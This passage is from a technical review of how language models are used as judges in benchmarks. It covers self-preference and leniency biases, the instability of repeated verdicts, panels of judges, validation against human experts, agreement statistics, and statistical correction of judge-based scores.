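| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

Win rates alone would be a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above almost every competitor, but the other judges also put its answers first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B seldom ranked its own answer highly, yet it ranked it higher than the other judges did. Raw scores can also be misleading, because judges use the scale differently. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher.

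Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons between pairs of answers. Qwen 2.5's answers were the strongest and Yi 1.5's the weakest, so Qwen seemed strongly biased and Yi seemed unbiased when the researchers compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, both families got 7.6 percentage points more support from their own judge.

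The simplest remedy is to use a judge that isn't related to any of the candidates. If every suitable judge is related to one, the evaluator can use judges from several families and publish their scores separately. A general rubric doesn't help much. In the medical study, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did when they used five criteria, and 1.26 places higher without them. Scoring answers separately does help. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found much stronger self-preference when a judge chose between two answers than when it scored each one separately.

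The doctors' review was unfinished, so the medical figures compare each judge with the other judges rather than with correct verdicts. For part of their study, Pombal and colleagues could check the verdicts directly. They turned the automatic tests for programming problems into rubric criteria, so a program could determine which criteria each answer met. When an answer failed a criterion, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark it as met if the answer was its own as it was if the answer came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on these problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy doesn't rule out a large bias.

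On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by people, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four points. These figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of five other judges. Llama 4 Maverick, however, was less likely to overrate its own answers than those of unrelated models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy.

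### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts too many wrong answers from every candidate. One cause is missing knowledge, and another may be a tendency to respond positively instead of critically, which *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) calls optimism bias.

The evaluator can measure leniency by giving the judge answers that experts know are wrong, mixed with right ones. The right ones are needed because a judge that rejected everything would make no errors on the wrong ones. Suppose a judge passes 95 of 100 right answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones. After the evaluator adds "be strict" to the prompt, the judge passes 80 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. False positives fall by more than half, but correct verdicts drop from 175 to 172. A candidate that is right half the time would score 57.5% under the first prompt and 44% under the second.

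YESciEval, presented at the ACL conference in 2025, applied this idea to scientific summaries. Four open models used abstracts of relevant papers to answer 73 biomedical questions and 348 research questions from 33 fields. The same models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including correctness, completeness and readability.

To expose over-generous judges, D'Souza and colleagues made a subtle and an extreme damaged version of each answer for each quality being graded. For correctness, the subtle version added a sentence from an answer on a related topic, and the extreme version added a sentence of sports news. For example, one summary about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean ended with a report of an Olympic basketball final. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest judge, still gave the extreme versions an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness.

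The researchers tried to train this judge to be more critical. Training it on the four models' evaluations of undamaged answers made it even more generous. They then added reinforcement learning that rewarded scores of 1 for extreme damage and no more than 3 for subtle damage. The judge became too harsh when this second stage used only damaged answers. When the stage also included undamaged answers, the judge gave about 1 to the extreme versions and 3 to the subtle ones, and still scored the undamaged answers fairly high.

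The experiment shows that training can change a judge's leniency, but it doesn't show whether the trained judge agrees with scientists, because no human graded the answers. The researchers chose the target scores, and someone else might not give a sound summary with one irrelevant sentence 1 out of 5 for correctness. The researchers also trained and tested the judge on the same kinds of damage, so it may have learned to notice misplaced text without getting better at finding a wrong reaction rate.

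Other recent judges have been lenient with science answers. In Deng and colleagues' study of student answers, Qwen 2.5 72B was generally more generous than the human graders and often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct. Most of Ospanov and colleagues' judges were too generous with olympiad proofs. Candidates or their developers can also shape answers to get higher scores from a judge, so an evaluator should repeat these bias tests after a benchmark becomes well known.

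### Repeated runs and prompt wording

An unstable judge gives different verdicts on the same response. Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls the amount of randomness. Setting it to zero doesn't remove all the variation. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly changes the calculations inside the model, which can change a close decision. *The Stability Trap* (2026) cites a study in which models' accuracy varied by up to 15% across identical runs at the most deterministic settings.

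An evaluator can measure a judge's instability by having it grade the same responses several times. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero, with caching turned off so that the service can't return a stored reply. Consistent verdicts don't prove that the judge is accurate. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested this way, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it also had the largest order bias. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also warns that a judge can be very stable and still agree little with human raters.

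*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that rephrasing the prompt, switching judges or changing the temperature can reverse a ranking. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this variation, and the problem gets worse with more data.

Suppose one reasonable judge prompt gives a candidate 62% and another gives it 58%. With 200 responses, the standard error is about 3.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval around 62% includes 58%. With 20,000 responses, the standard error is about 0.3 points and the interval excludes 58%, but the evaluator still has no better reason to prefer the first prompt. A sensible precaution is to write several equivalent prompts before seeing any scores, grade the same sample with each, and report the range of scores.

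### Changes behind an unchanged model name

Most evaluators use a judge that runs on a company's servers and identify it by a model name. They can't see whether the company has changed the model or the software behind that name. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (September 2026) tested whether sending the same request to the same model name gives the same result later. They preregistered the audit, setting the required results before collecting the data, and didn't relax those requirements afterwards.

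In the first part, a model wrote four step-by-step solutions to each of 80 arithmetic problems. The judge read part of each solution and estimated the probability that its final answer was right. The researchers repeated a tenth of these measurements in the same session and compared how the original and repeated estimates ranked the four solutions. The median rank correlation was 0.40, below the 0.90 they had required, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

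In the second part, the judge ranked ten candidates in each of 100 requests. At least 24 hours later, the researchers sent exactly the same requests again. Only 78 of the 100 rankings were identical, fewer than the required 99. Every request had gone through, every reply was in the right format, and the recorded details, including the model name, hadn't changed.

These numbers exaggerate the instability of ordinary grading. In the first part, only 16% of the problems had both right and wrong solutions, so on most problems the judge had no right solutions to rank above wrong ones. The probability estimates changed by a median of 0.007, but many were so close together that even this was enough to reorder the solutions. A simulation with 748,000 calls to the judge failed to reach 0.90 in any of 500 trials, because averaging can't separate solutions that are practically tied. In the second part,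 the judge's first choice was the same in 95 of 100 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings matched. A yes-or-no verdict should be more stable than a full ranking when the answer is clearly right or wrong, but verdicts on answers close to a pass threshold are more likely to change.

In a follow-up, 80.5% of rankings matched when the researchers repeated the requests on the same day and 80.0% matched across days, so the delay didn't cause the differences. The audit therefore didn't detect a company changing its model, but it showed that results can vary this much without any evidence of a change. The recorded details don't help distinguish a model change from ordinary variation. Median agreement was between 74% and 88% across four providers.

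To detect a real change in a judge, an evaluator has to know how much its verdicts normally vary. The evaluator could keep 200 responses as a control set and grade them twice on the first day. Suppose six verdicts differ between the two runs. A month later, 19 differ from the first run, with 16 changing from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. These changes are well above the normal variation and would raise the score on those responses by 6.5 points. The evaluator should then regrade the old candidates before comparing them with new ones.

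### Fixed judges, repeated grading and panels

An *open-weight* judge is a model whose files anyone can download and keep, so no company can change it later and other researchers can repeat the grading with the same version. However, it may know less than the best commercial judge, and its biases won't change either. Running it privately doesn't guarantee identical replies. Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, with software designed to make results independent of batch size. It was more stable than the shared services while the server was quiet, but under load, disagreement rose more than eightfold, to about the same level as theirs. Evaluators who run their own judge should therefore keep other work off the server during grading and rerun the control set afterwards.

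Repeated grading reduces random variation but not mistakes that the judge makes every time. Deng and colleagues ran their open-weight judge ten times on each student answer and left the answer for a person to grade unless enough runs agreed. When they raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, accuracy on right-or-wrong grading rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, and the share of answers the judge graded fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. With ten runs, 95% agreement means all ten must match, so the judge was still wrong on almost a fifth of the answers it graded the same way every time.

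A panel of different judges can also correct mistakes that one judge would repeat, as long as the others don't share them. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will accept only 2.8% of wrong answers. If instead all three accept the same 5% of wrong answers, and the rest of their mistakes are independent, the majority will accept about 5.8%. Adding more judges that share those mistakes could bring this closer to 5% but never below it.

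Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even a very large panel would be worth less than 2.6.

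The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These are language tasks, so the correlation may differ for science answers. The comparison is also slightly unfair to panels, because an evaluator needs answers graded by people to know which judge is best. Without them, using a panel avoids relying on one judge that turns out to be poor.

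Panels also reduce self-preference, because only some of the judges are related to any one candidate. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and less biased, but some bias remained. Awuni and colleagues found that replacing a panel balanced across all four families with one in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons. An evaluator should use the same panel for every candidate, because removing a different judge for each one would give some candidates a more lenient panel than others.

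Disagreement among the judges on a panel can help decide which responses an expert should read first. The expert should also read some responses on which all the judges agree, since about one in 11 unanimous verdicts in Kohli's main test was wrong.

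## Testing the judge against human experts

When every judge on a panel makes the same mistake, the evaluator can detect it only if people grade the same answers. In a *validation study*, experts grade a sample of the candidates' answers, and the evaluator compares their marks with the judge's. The result applies only to the judge model, prompt and kind of answer tested, so changing any of them requires a new study.

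### Designing the study

The sample should come from the answers that the judge will grade. It should include answers from every candidate and every level of difficulty, because a judge may catch a weak model's obvious mistakes but miss a strong model's subtle ones. It shouldn't include answers that the evaluator used while adjusting the judge's prompt, since the prompt may fit those unusually well.

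At least two experts then grade every answer, using the same rubric or reference as the judge. They work separately and don't know which model wrote an answer or what the judge decided. Whoever set the task shouldn't be one of the graders, because they know what an unclear criterion was supposed to mean, while the judge has only the wording. For *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law cases, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) also collected grades from each task's creator, but left them out when measuring how well the reviewers agreed.

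*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows most of this design. The study drew three items at random from each of 53 diseases or conditions. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics graded the answers without seeing one another's verdicts or the judge's. The study scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician settled the verdict on any criterion where those two disagreed. But every answer came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the study can't show whether the judge grades some models more generously than others.

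The evaluator should measure agreement among the experts before looking at the judge's results. A kappa of 0.6 between judge and expert is poor if the experts reach 0.9 with each other, but if the experts reach only 0.6, the judge agrees with them about as well as another expert would.

Fixing the required result in advance also helps. In the clinical benchmark, the judge qualified if its agreement score was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition is easier to meet with fewer answers, because a small sample gives a wide interval. A safer rule requires the lower end of the interval to be above a fixed threshold.

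The comparison between judge and experts is worth making at three levels:

- Results for each criterion show which parts of a rubric the judge can't apply. When researchers tested models on images of skin lesions, for example, the models could stand in for human graders on color but struggled with shape.
- Results for each answer show whether the judge's errors add up to a wrong pass or fail.
- Results for each candidate show whether the judge favors one model over another.

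*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a set of report-writing tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, uses a *bias index* to measure how much a judge's bias varies between candidates. For each of three candidates, it subtracts the share of criteria that the experts marked as met from the share that the judge marked as met. The index is the largest of these differences minus the smallest. If the judge's share is 5 points too high for one candidate, 2 points too high for another and 1 point too low for the third, the index is 6. If it is 5 points too high for all three, the index is zero, and the judge would probably still rank the candidates as the experts do.

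In *ProfBench*, letting a judge reason for longer generally brought its grades closer to the experts' grades, but also increased its bias towards particular models.

### Why 93% agreement can mean very little

Most answers on a hard benchmark are wrong, so two graders can agree on nearly all the answers without agreeing on which ones are right. Suppose an expert and a judge grade the same 1,000 answers and each pass 50, but only 15 answers are passed by both. They still agree on 930 of the 1,000, because both fail 915.

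| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Judge fails | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judge and the expert agree on 930 of the 1,000 answers, or 93%. A judge that rejected every answer would agree with the expert more often, on 95%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.26. If the expert is right, the judge missed 35 of the 50 correct answers, and 35 of the 50 answers it passed are wrong. Both graders pass 5% of the answers, so comparing their pass rates would not reveal these errors.

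Many benchmarks with rubrics report *macro-F1* instead of kappa. The F1 for a verdict is twice the number of answers that received it from both graders, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. In this example, F1 is 2 × 15 ÷ (50 + 50) = 0.30 for passes and 2 × 915 ÷ (950 + 950) = 0.96 for fails, and macro-F1 is their average, 0.63. The judge that rejects everything would score 0.49. Macro-F1 gives rare passes as much weight as common fails, but readers still need the two separate F1 scores to see that this judge is very poor at recognising right answers.

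A low pass rate also makes a simple random sample less useful. A random 240 of these 1,000 answers would include only about 12 that the expert passes, too few to measure how many correct answers the judge fails. The evaluator could instead have the expert grade all 50 answers that the judge passed and a random 190 of the 950 it failed. The expert would pass 15 of the first group and, on average, 7 of the second.

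Each of the 190 answers represents five, so the 7 missed answers among them represent 35. The judge's sensitivity is therefore 15 ÷ (15 + 35), or 30%. The standard error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the random sample. Leaving out the weights would wrongly give a sensitivity of 15 ÷ 22, or 68%.

Counting criteria instead of answers can make a study look larger than it is. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 matching decisions on 2,750 answers to 250 cases. A judge that misinterprets a case will probably get several of its criteria wrong, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole answers or cases.

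### What published validations report

The two OpenAI science benchmarks with rubrics provide little evidence of how well their judges match experts. The FrontierScience paper states that the judge's verdicts on research tasks "did not meaningfully differ from human judgments". In the main text, Wang and colleagues don't support this with a number or say how many answers people graded. The best models they tested pass only about 25% of the research tasks, so even high raw agreement would be weak evidence. Without a table of verdicts or a chance-corrected statistic, readers can't tell what "meaningfully" means here. The paper does list its reliance on the judge's abilities as a limitation.

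For LifeSciBench, Liu and colleagues describe a sensible test of the judge. Independent experts graded a sample of answers chosen to cover different kinds of task, and the researchers compared the experts' total scores and pass/fail verdicts with the judge's. The researchers say they report the correlation, average error and pass/fail agreement, but these results appear in neither the main text nor the appendices. The paper does include ratings of the tasks themselves by 453 other experts, more than 96% of which were favorable on each of four questions. These ratings are evidence that the tasks are realistic, but not that the judge grades answers correctly.

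In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and used a copy of the original model to grade them against criteria extracted from published papers. In a study that took 225 hours, machine-learning experts approved 84% of the criteria and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of research goals. This preference suggests that the grades favored better plans on average, which Goel and colleagues say is enough for training. But a benchmark that reports pass rates needs the judge's individual verdicts to be correct, and neither percentage measures whether they were.

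*PaperBench* (2025), which asks AI agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, reports figures on how well its judge performs. The judge checks hundreds of small requirements for each paper. To test it, the benchmark's makers prepared partial reproductions of five papers and graded them by hand.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
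| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| Random verdicts | 0.49 | $0 |

The makers chose o3-mini, which was almost as accurate as o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. It is hard to tell whether its score of 0.83 is good, because the main text doesn't report how well two people would have agreed. People also wrote the test reproductions from scratch or adapted them from the original researchers' code, whereas in practice the judge grades submissions from agents, the best of which scored 21%. An agent's half-finished code could be easier or harder for the judge to follow.

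HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, has the largest of these tests. *MeditronFO* (2026), a study of clinical language models, reports that it contains 29,511 judgments of whether an answer meets a criterion, each labeled by two to five physicians and drawn from 3,671 conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, the original judge, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709. The open model Gemma 4 31B reached 0.698, and physicians scored against their colleagues in the same way reached 0.672.

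A judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine. Suppose each physician gives the profession's majority view 85% of the time, and their departures from it are independent. Two physicians would then agree on 74.5% of criteria (0.85² + 0.15²), while a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each of them on 85%. The judge would score higher because it never departs from the majority view, even where that view is wrong.

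Two judges that agree with physicians at similar rates can also give different scores. *MeditronFO* tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, with Gemma as the judge. The model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of the test than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the judge, but higher on the full test and its hard subset. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge has graded them.

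### Agreement on models and agreement on single answers

A judge can rank models much as experts do and still be unreliable on individual answers. Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on experiment planning in chemistry. Ten AI agents each had five simulated experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained how a catalyst behaved. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored several steps of the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2. The researchers averaged the two judges' scores, excluding those each judge gave its own reasoning.

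Two researchers trained in chemistry independently scored 60 pieces of reasoning, six from each agent. They didn't know which agent had written each piece or what the judges had decided. The study covered two steps: predicting how an experiment would turn out under each mechanism, and designing an experiment that would tell the mechanisms apart. The table gives rank correlations.

| | Judges with first expert | Judges with second expert | Experts with each other |
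|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, average for each agent | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Prediction, single pieces of reasoning | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Design, average for each agent | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Design, single pieces of reasoning | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The judges graded the prediction step about as well as a third expert would have. The correlations are higher for whole agents than for single predictions because random errors partly cancel when six scores are averaged, and because the agents differed a lot in ability. These results support using the judges to rank agents on this step, but they give much less support for telling a developer that a particular prediction was poor.

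On design, the experts agreed with each other about individual pieces of reasoning noticeably more than the judges agreed with either expert. The figures for whole agents are based on only ten data points. The 95% confidence interval for the experts' figure of 0.60, for example, runs from −0.26 to 0.91, so Kuroki and colleagues treat their conclusions about design as tentative. The expert sample also included no design that both judges had scored zero, which left the bottom of the scale untested. Deliberately including low-scoring answers would have avoided this.

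Correlation also ignores constant errors. A judge that scores every answer two points too high on a ten-point scale has a correlation of 1 with the experts, but with a pass threshold of seven, it passes answers the experts scored at five. Validating pass rates must therefore include measuring the average difference between judge and experts and the share of answers the judge puts on the wrong side of the threshold.

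Even experts can reward reasoning that reads well but doesn't help. When Kuroki and colleagues gave nine of the agents more explicit instructions for each step, the judges scored all nine higher on prediction. But the agents did not clearly get better at finding the right mechanism. Their accuracy changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. Where a task has a measurable outcome, that outcome can be used to check both the judge and the experts.

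### Can the judge replace one of the experts?

Researchers can't tell from a correlation or an F1 score alone whether a judge is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed the *alt-test*, which gives a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 answers that they have graded.

The evaluator leaves out one expert at a time and checks whether the judge or that expert agrees better with the remaining experts. Suppose three experts have graded 100 answers. With the first expert left out, the judge agrees better with the other two on 20 answers, the first expert agrees better on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as the expert on 75% of answers, and the expert is at least as good as the judge on 80%.

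The judge is slightly worse than the first expert but far cheaper, so the test allows it a margin. Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.20 when the human graders are experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.10 for crowd workers. The judge "wins" against an expert if its deficit is significantly smaller than the margin. Here the deficit is 0.05, and the judge wins with a margin of 0.20 (p is about 0.014, before a correction for testing several experts) but not with a margin of 0.10. The evaluator repeats this for each expert and calculates the *winning rate*, the share of experts against whom the judge wins. The judge passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

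A judge that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute for one expert, given what experts cost, but it can still be measurably worse than that expert and even worse than the majority of a panel. A judge may also fail only because the sample was too small. With 40 answers in the same proportions as above, the judge would fail even with the larger margin.

For the German law benchmark, Nagl and colleagues compared model and human grading on 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using it, and one from a model. Three of five reviewers graded each solution blind, and the case's creator also graded it. The main judge, GPT-5.4 mini, looked good on the usual measures. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, its pass or fail verdicts had a kappa of 0.60, and on average it was almost exactly as strict as the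 reviewers.

On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed the alt-test against the reviewers with a winning rate of 0.60, while four other judges failed. Nagl and colleagues also ran a version that measured how close the judge and each reviewer came to the creator's grade. GPT-5.4 mini again passed on human-written solutions with 0.60, but its winning rate on model-written ones was zero. This version used a margin of 0.20. They describe it as stricter than the 0.15 they used in the test against the reviewers, but a larger margin is easier to meet.

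The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used only 15 model-written solutions. Each reviewer had graded about nine of them on average, and a test that small is hard to pass. The passes are uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.95 for the main judge's winning rate. But the drop on model-written solutions appeared with all six judges, and the main judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64. Models can write fluent, well-organised solutions that apply the wrong law, and these may be harder to grade than a student's visibly confused work. Evaluators can use graded student exams to develop a judge, but should validate it on answers from models.

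The alt-test works best when the same people grade every answer, which is difficult if each expert covers a narrow field. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) allows different people to grade different answers. It repeatedly draws at least three human grades for each answer, replaces one with the judge's grade, and measures how much agreement within the group changes. By default, disagreement may rise by no more than 10%. If the experts' chance-corrected agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so with three graders agreement may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The judge passes if the fall is significantly smaller than this limit.

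Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and success depended mainly on the task. About 100 items were often enough for the test. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, the number of passes rose to 95 (47%). An evaluator who tries several prompts should choose one using answers outside the test sample, because the prompt that does best on that sample will have done so partly by luck.

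### When the experts disagree

Experts often disagree enough to limit what validating a judge against them can establish. In the German law study, the highest and lowest of the three blind marks for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. On HealthBench, physicians disagree in about 22.5% of cases, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* argues that this disagreement limits how high any judge can score.

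Better criteria can probably raise that ceiling. When two more experts regraded 1,127 verdicts from *ProfBench*, agreement among the graders was 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Most of its criteria are met if a report states a specific fact or conclusion, and the writers had to make each one usable on its own. ProfBench covers different subjects from HealthBench, so we can't attribute all of the higher agreement to the wording. Still, a low kappa between experts is a good reason to reread the rubric before concluding that the judge is at fault.

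After they finish grading, the experts should explain their disagreements to each other. Some will be slips that one of them can correct. If both experts read a criterion carefully but understood it differently, the evaluator should rewrite it and have both grade a new set of answers. The published agreement figure should come from the grades given before any discussion, since experts are more likely to agree on an answer after discussing it.

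A further expert can settle the remaining differences to produce a single set of labels, but a judge's score against those labels is not directly comparable with the experts' scores against each other. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that were worded identically for both, with a kappa of 0.51. On HealthBench's measure, they scored 0.756 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels, which their own verdicts had helped to determine. The benchmark uses 0.756 as the standard for its judges. A judge that scored 0.80 against the final labels would meet that standard, although both physicians were much closer to those labels. The fairest comparison would be with another physician who graded the same items but had no part in determining the labels.

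Leaving out disputed answers makes a judge look better than it is. Suppose two experts agree on 160 of 200 answers, and the judge matches them on 150 of those, or 94%. A third expert settles the other 40, and the judge matches 24 of those decisions, or 60%. Its overall agreement is 174 out of 200, or 87%. Both the 94% and the 87% are useful if the evaluator publishes them together. The first measures agreement on clear cases, and the second is lower because the judge does not do much better than chance on disputed ones.

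Some disputes reflect real differences of scientific opinion, which a third expert's vote doesn't settle. The evaluator can instead record every expert's verdict, for example that two out of three would pass the answer. The evaluator can then distinguish a judge that sided with a minority of experts from one that no expert supports. If experts disagree this way on most of a rubric, no judge can be validated against it. Omar and colleagues advise against running their test when chance-corrected agreement among the human graders is below 0.2, because the graders then have too little shared opinion for a judge to match.

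## Correcting and reporting the scores

Once a validation study has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator can work back from the judge's pass rate to the share of answers that are really right. The judge passes the right answers it recognises and the wrong answers it mistakes for right ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

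true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 passes 40% of model A's answers. The true rate of correct answers is (0.40 − 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.15), or about 31%. As a check, 1,000 answers would include about 313 correct ones. The judge would accept 297 of those and 103 of the 687 wrong ones, for a total of 400.

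The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that whether a judge overrates or underrates a candidate depends on the candidate's true score. The judge in this example overrates every candidate with a true score below 75% and underrates every candidate above that. On hard science benchmarks, candidates give many wrong answers that a judge can accept by mistake, so raw scores will usually be too high.

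The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any errors in the inputs. The formula can also give impossible results. If the same judge passed only 12% of a candidate's answers, the corrected score would be −4%. In that case, either the true score is probably near zero, or the judge's specificity is probably higher for this candidate than the validation sample suggested.

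### Separate error rates for each model

Now suppose the judge passes 45% of model B's answers. B's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge's specificity on them is only 0.75. With the same sensitivity, B's true rate is 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 29%. B led by five points in the raw scores, but A is ahead after the correction.

An evaluator who had measured the error rates only on A's answers would have missed this. Applying A's error rates to B gives a corrected score of 37.5%, which widens B's false lead to more than six points. Correcting both scores with the same error rates cannot reverse their ranking if J is positive, because both go through the same formula.

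Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in MMLU-Pro's biology questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge read their reasoning with the chosen option removed. The judge had to say whether the reasoning was good enough to reach the right answer. Fiedler then compared its verdicts with whether the model had picked the keyed option. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the results were:

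| Method | Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates for both | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |

The judge accepted 97.5% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using Qwen's error rates for both models made a wrong result worse, yet it still looked statistically reliable. Separate error rates removed that false confidence, but J was only 0.18 for Gemma, so the interval was too wide to be useful. Some of the judge's "errors" may have been fair, since a model can pick the right option after poor reasoning, but they still distort a score meant to measure how often the model picks the right option.

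Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between models with a confidence interval, but warns that an interval containing zero isn't enough to justify using the same correction for both. On the mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

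### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The validation sample gives only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and their uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, q₀ the specificity and q₁ the sensitivity. The judge grades n answers, and the experts have graded m₀ wrong answers and m₁ right ones.

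With 1,000 judged answers from model A and a separate validation sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected score of 31% has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval from 24% to 39%. Without accounting for the judge's errors, the interval would run from 37% to 43%, which is less than half as wide and excludes the corrected score.

The effect on the comparison is larger. B's raw lead of five points is 2.3 times its standard error, which most readers would accept as significant. After the correction, A leads by 2.7 points, give or take 12, so the evaluator can't say which model is better. Even if the error rates were known exactly, the gap would still have a standard error of about three points.

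Judge scores need correcting even when the judge agrees closely with experts. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated significance tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because even a small constant bias looks significant when the judge has little random error.

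About two-thirds of the variance in A's corrected score comes from the specificity estimate, because most of A's answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest grading a small pilot sample and then dividing the remaining expert labels unequally between right and wrong answers. For A, their rule calls for about 144 wrong answers and 56 right ones, which lowers the standard error from 3.7 to 3.4 points. Nobody knows beforehand which answers are right, so the experts have to keep grading until they have enough of each kind.

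Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 expert labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but that number is a poor guide for planning. The judge in the example has a specificity of 0.7 and passes 30% of answers, as it would if every answer were wrong. The corrected score is zero, and the interval is narrower because the part below zero is cut off. For a candidate with a true score of 50%, the variance formula requires about 640 labels to get an interval ten points wide from the same judge, even with unlimited judge grades.

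### Combining many judge grades with a few expert grades

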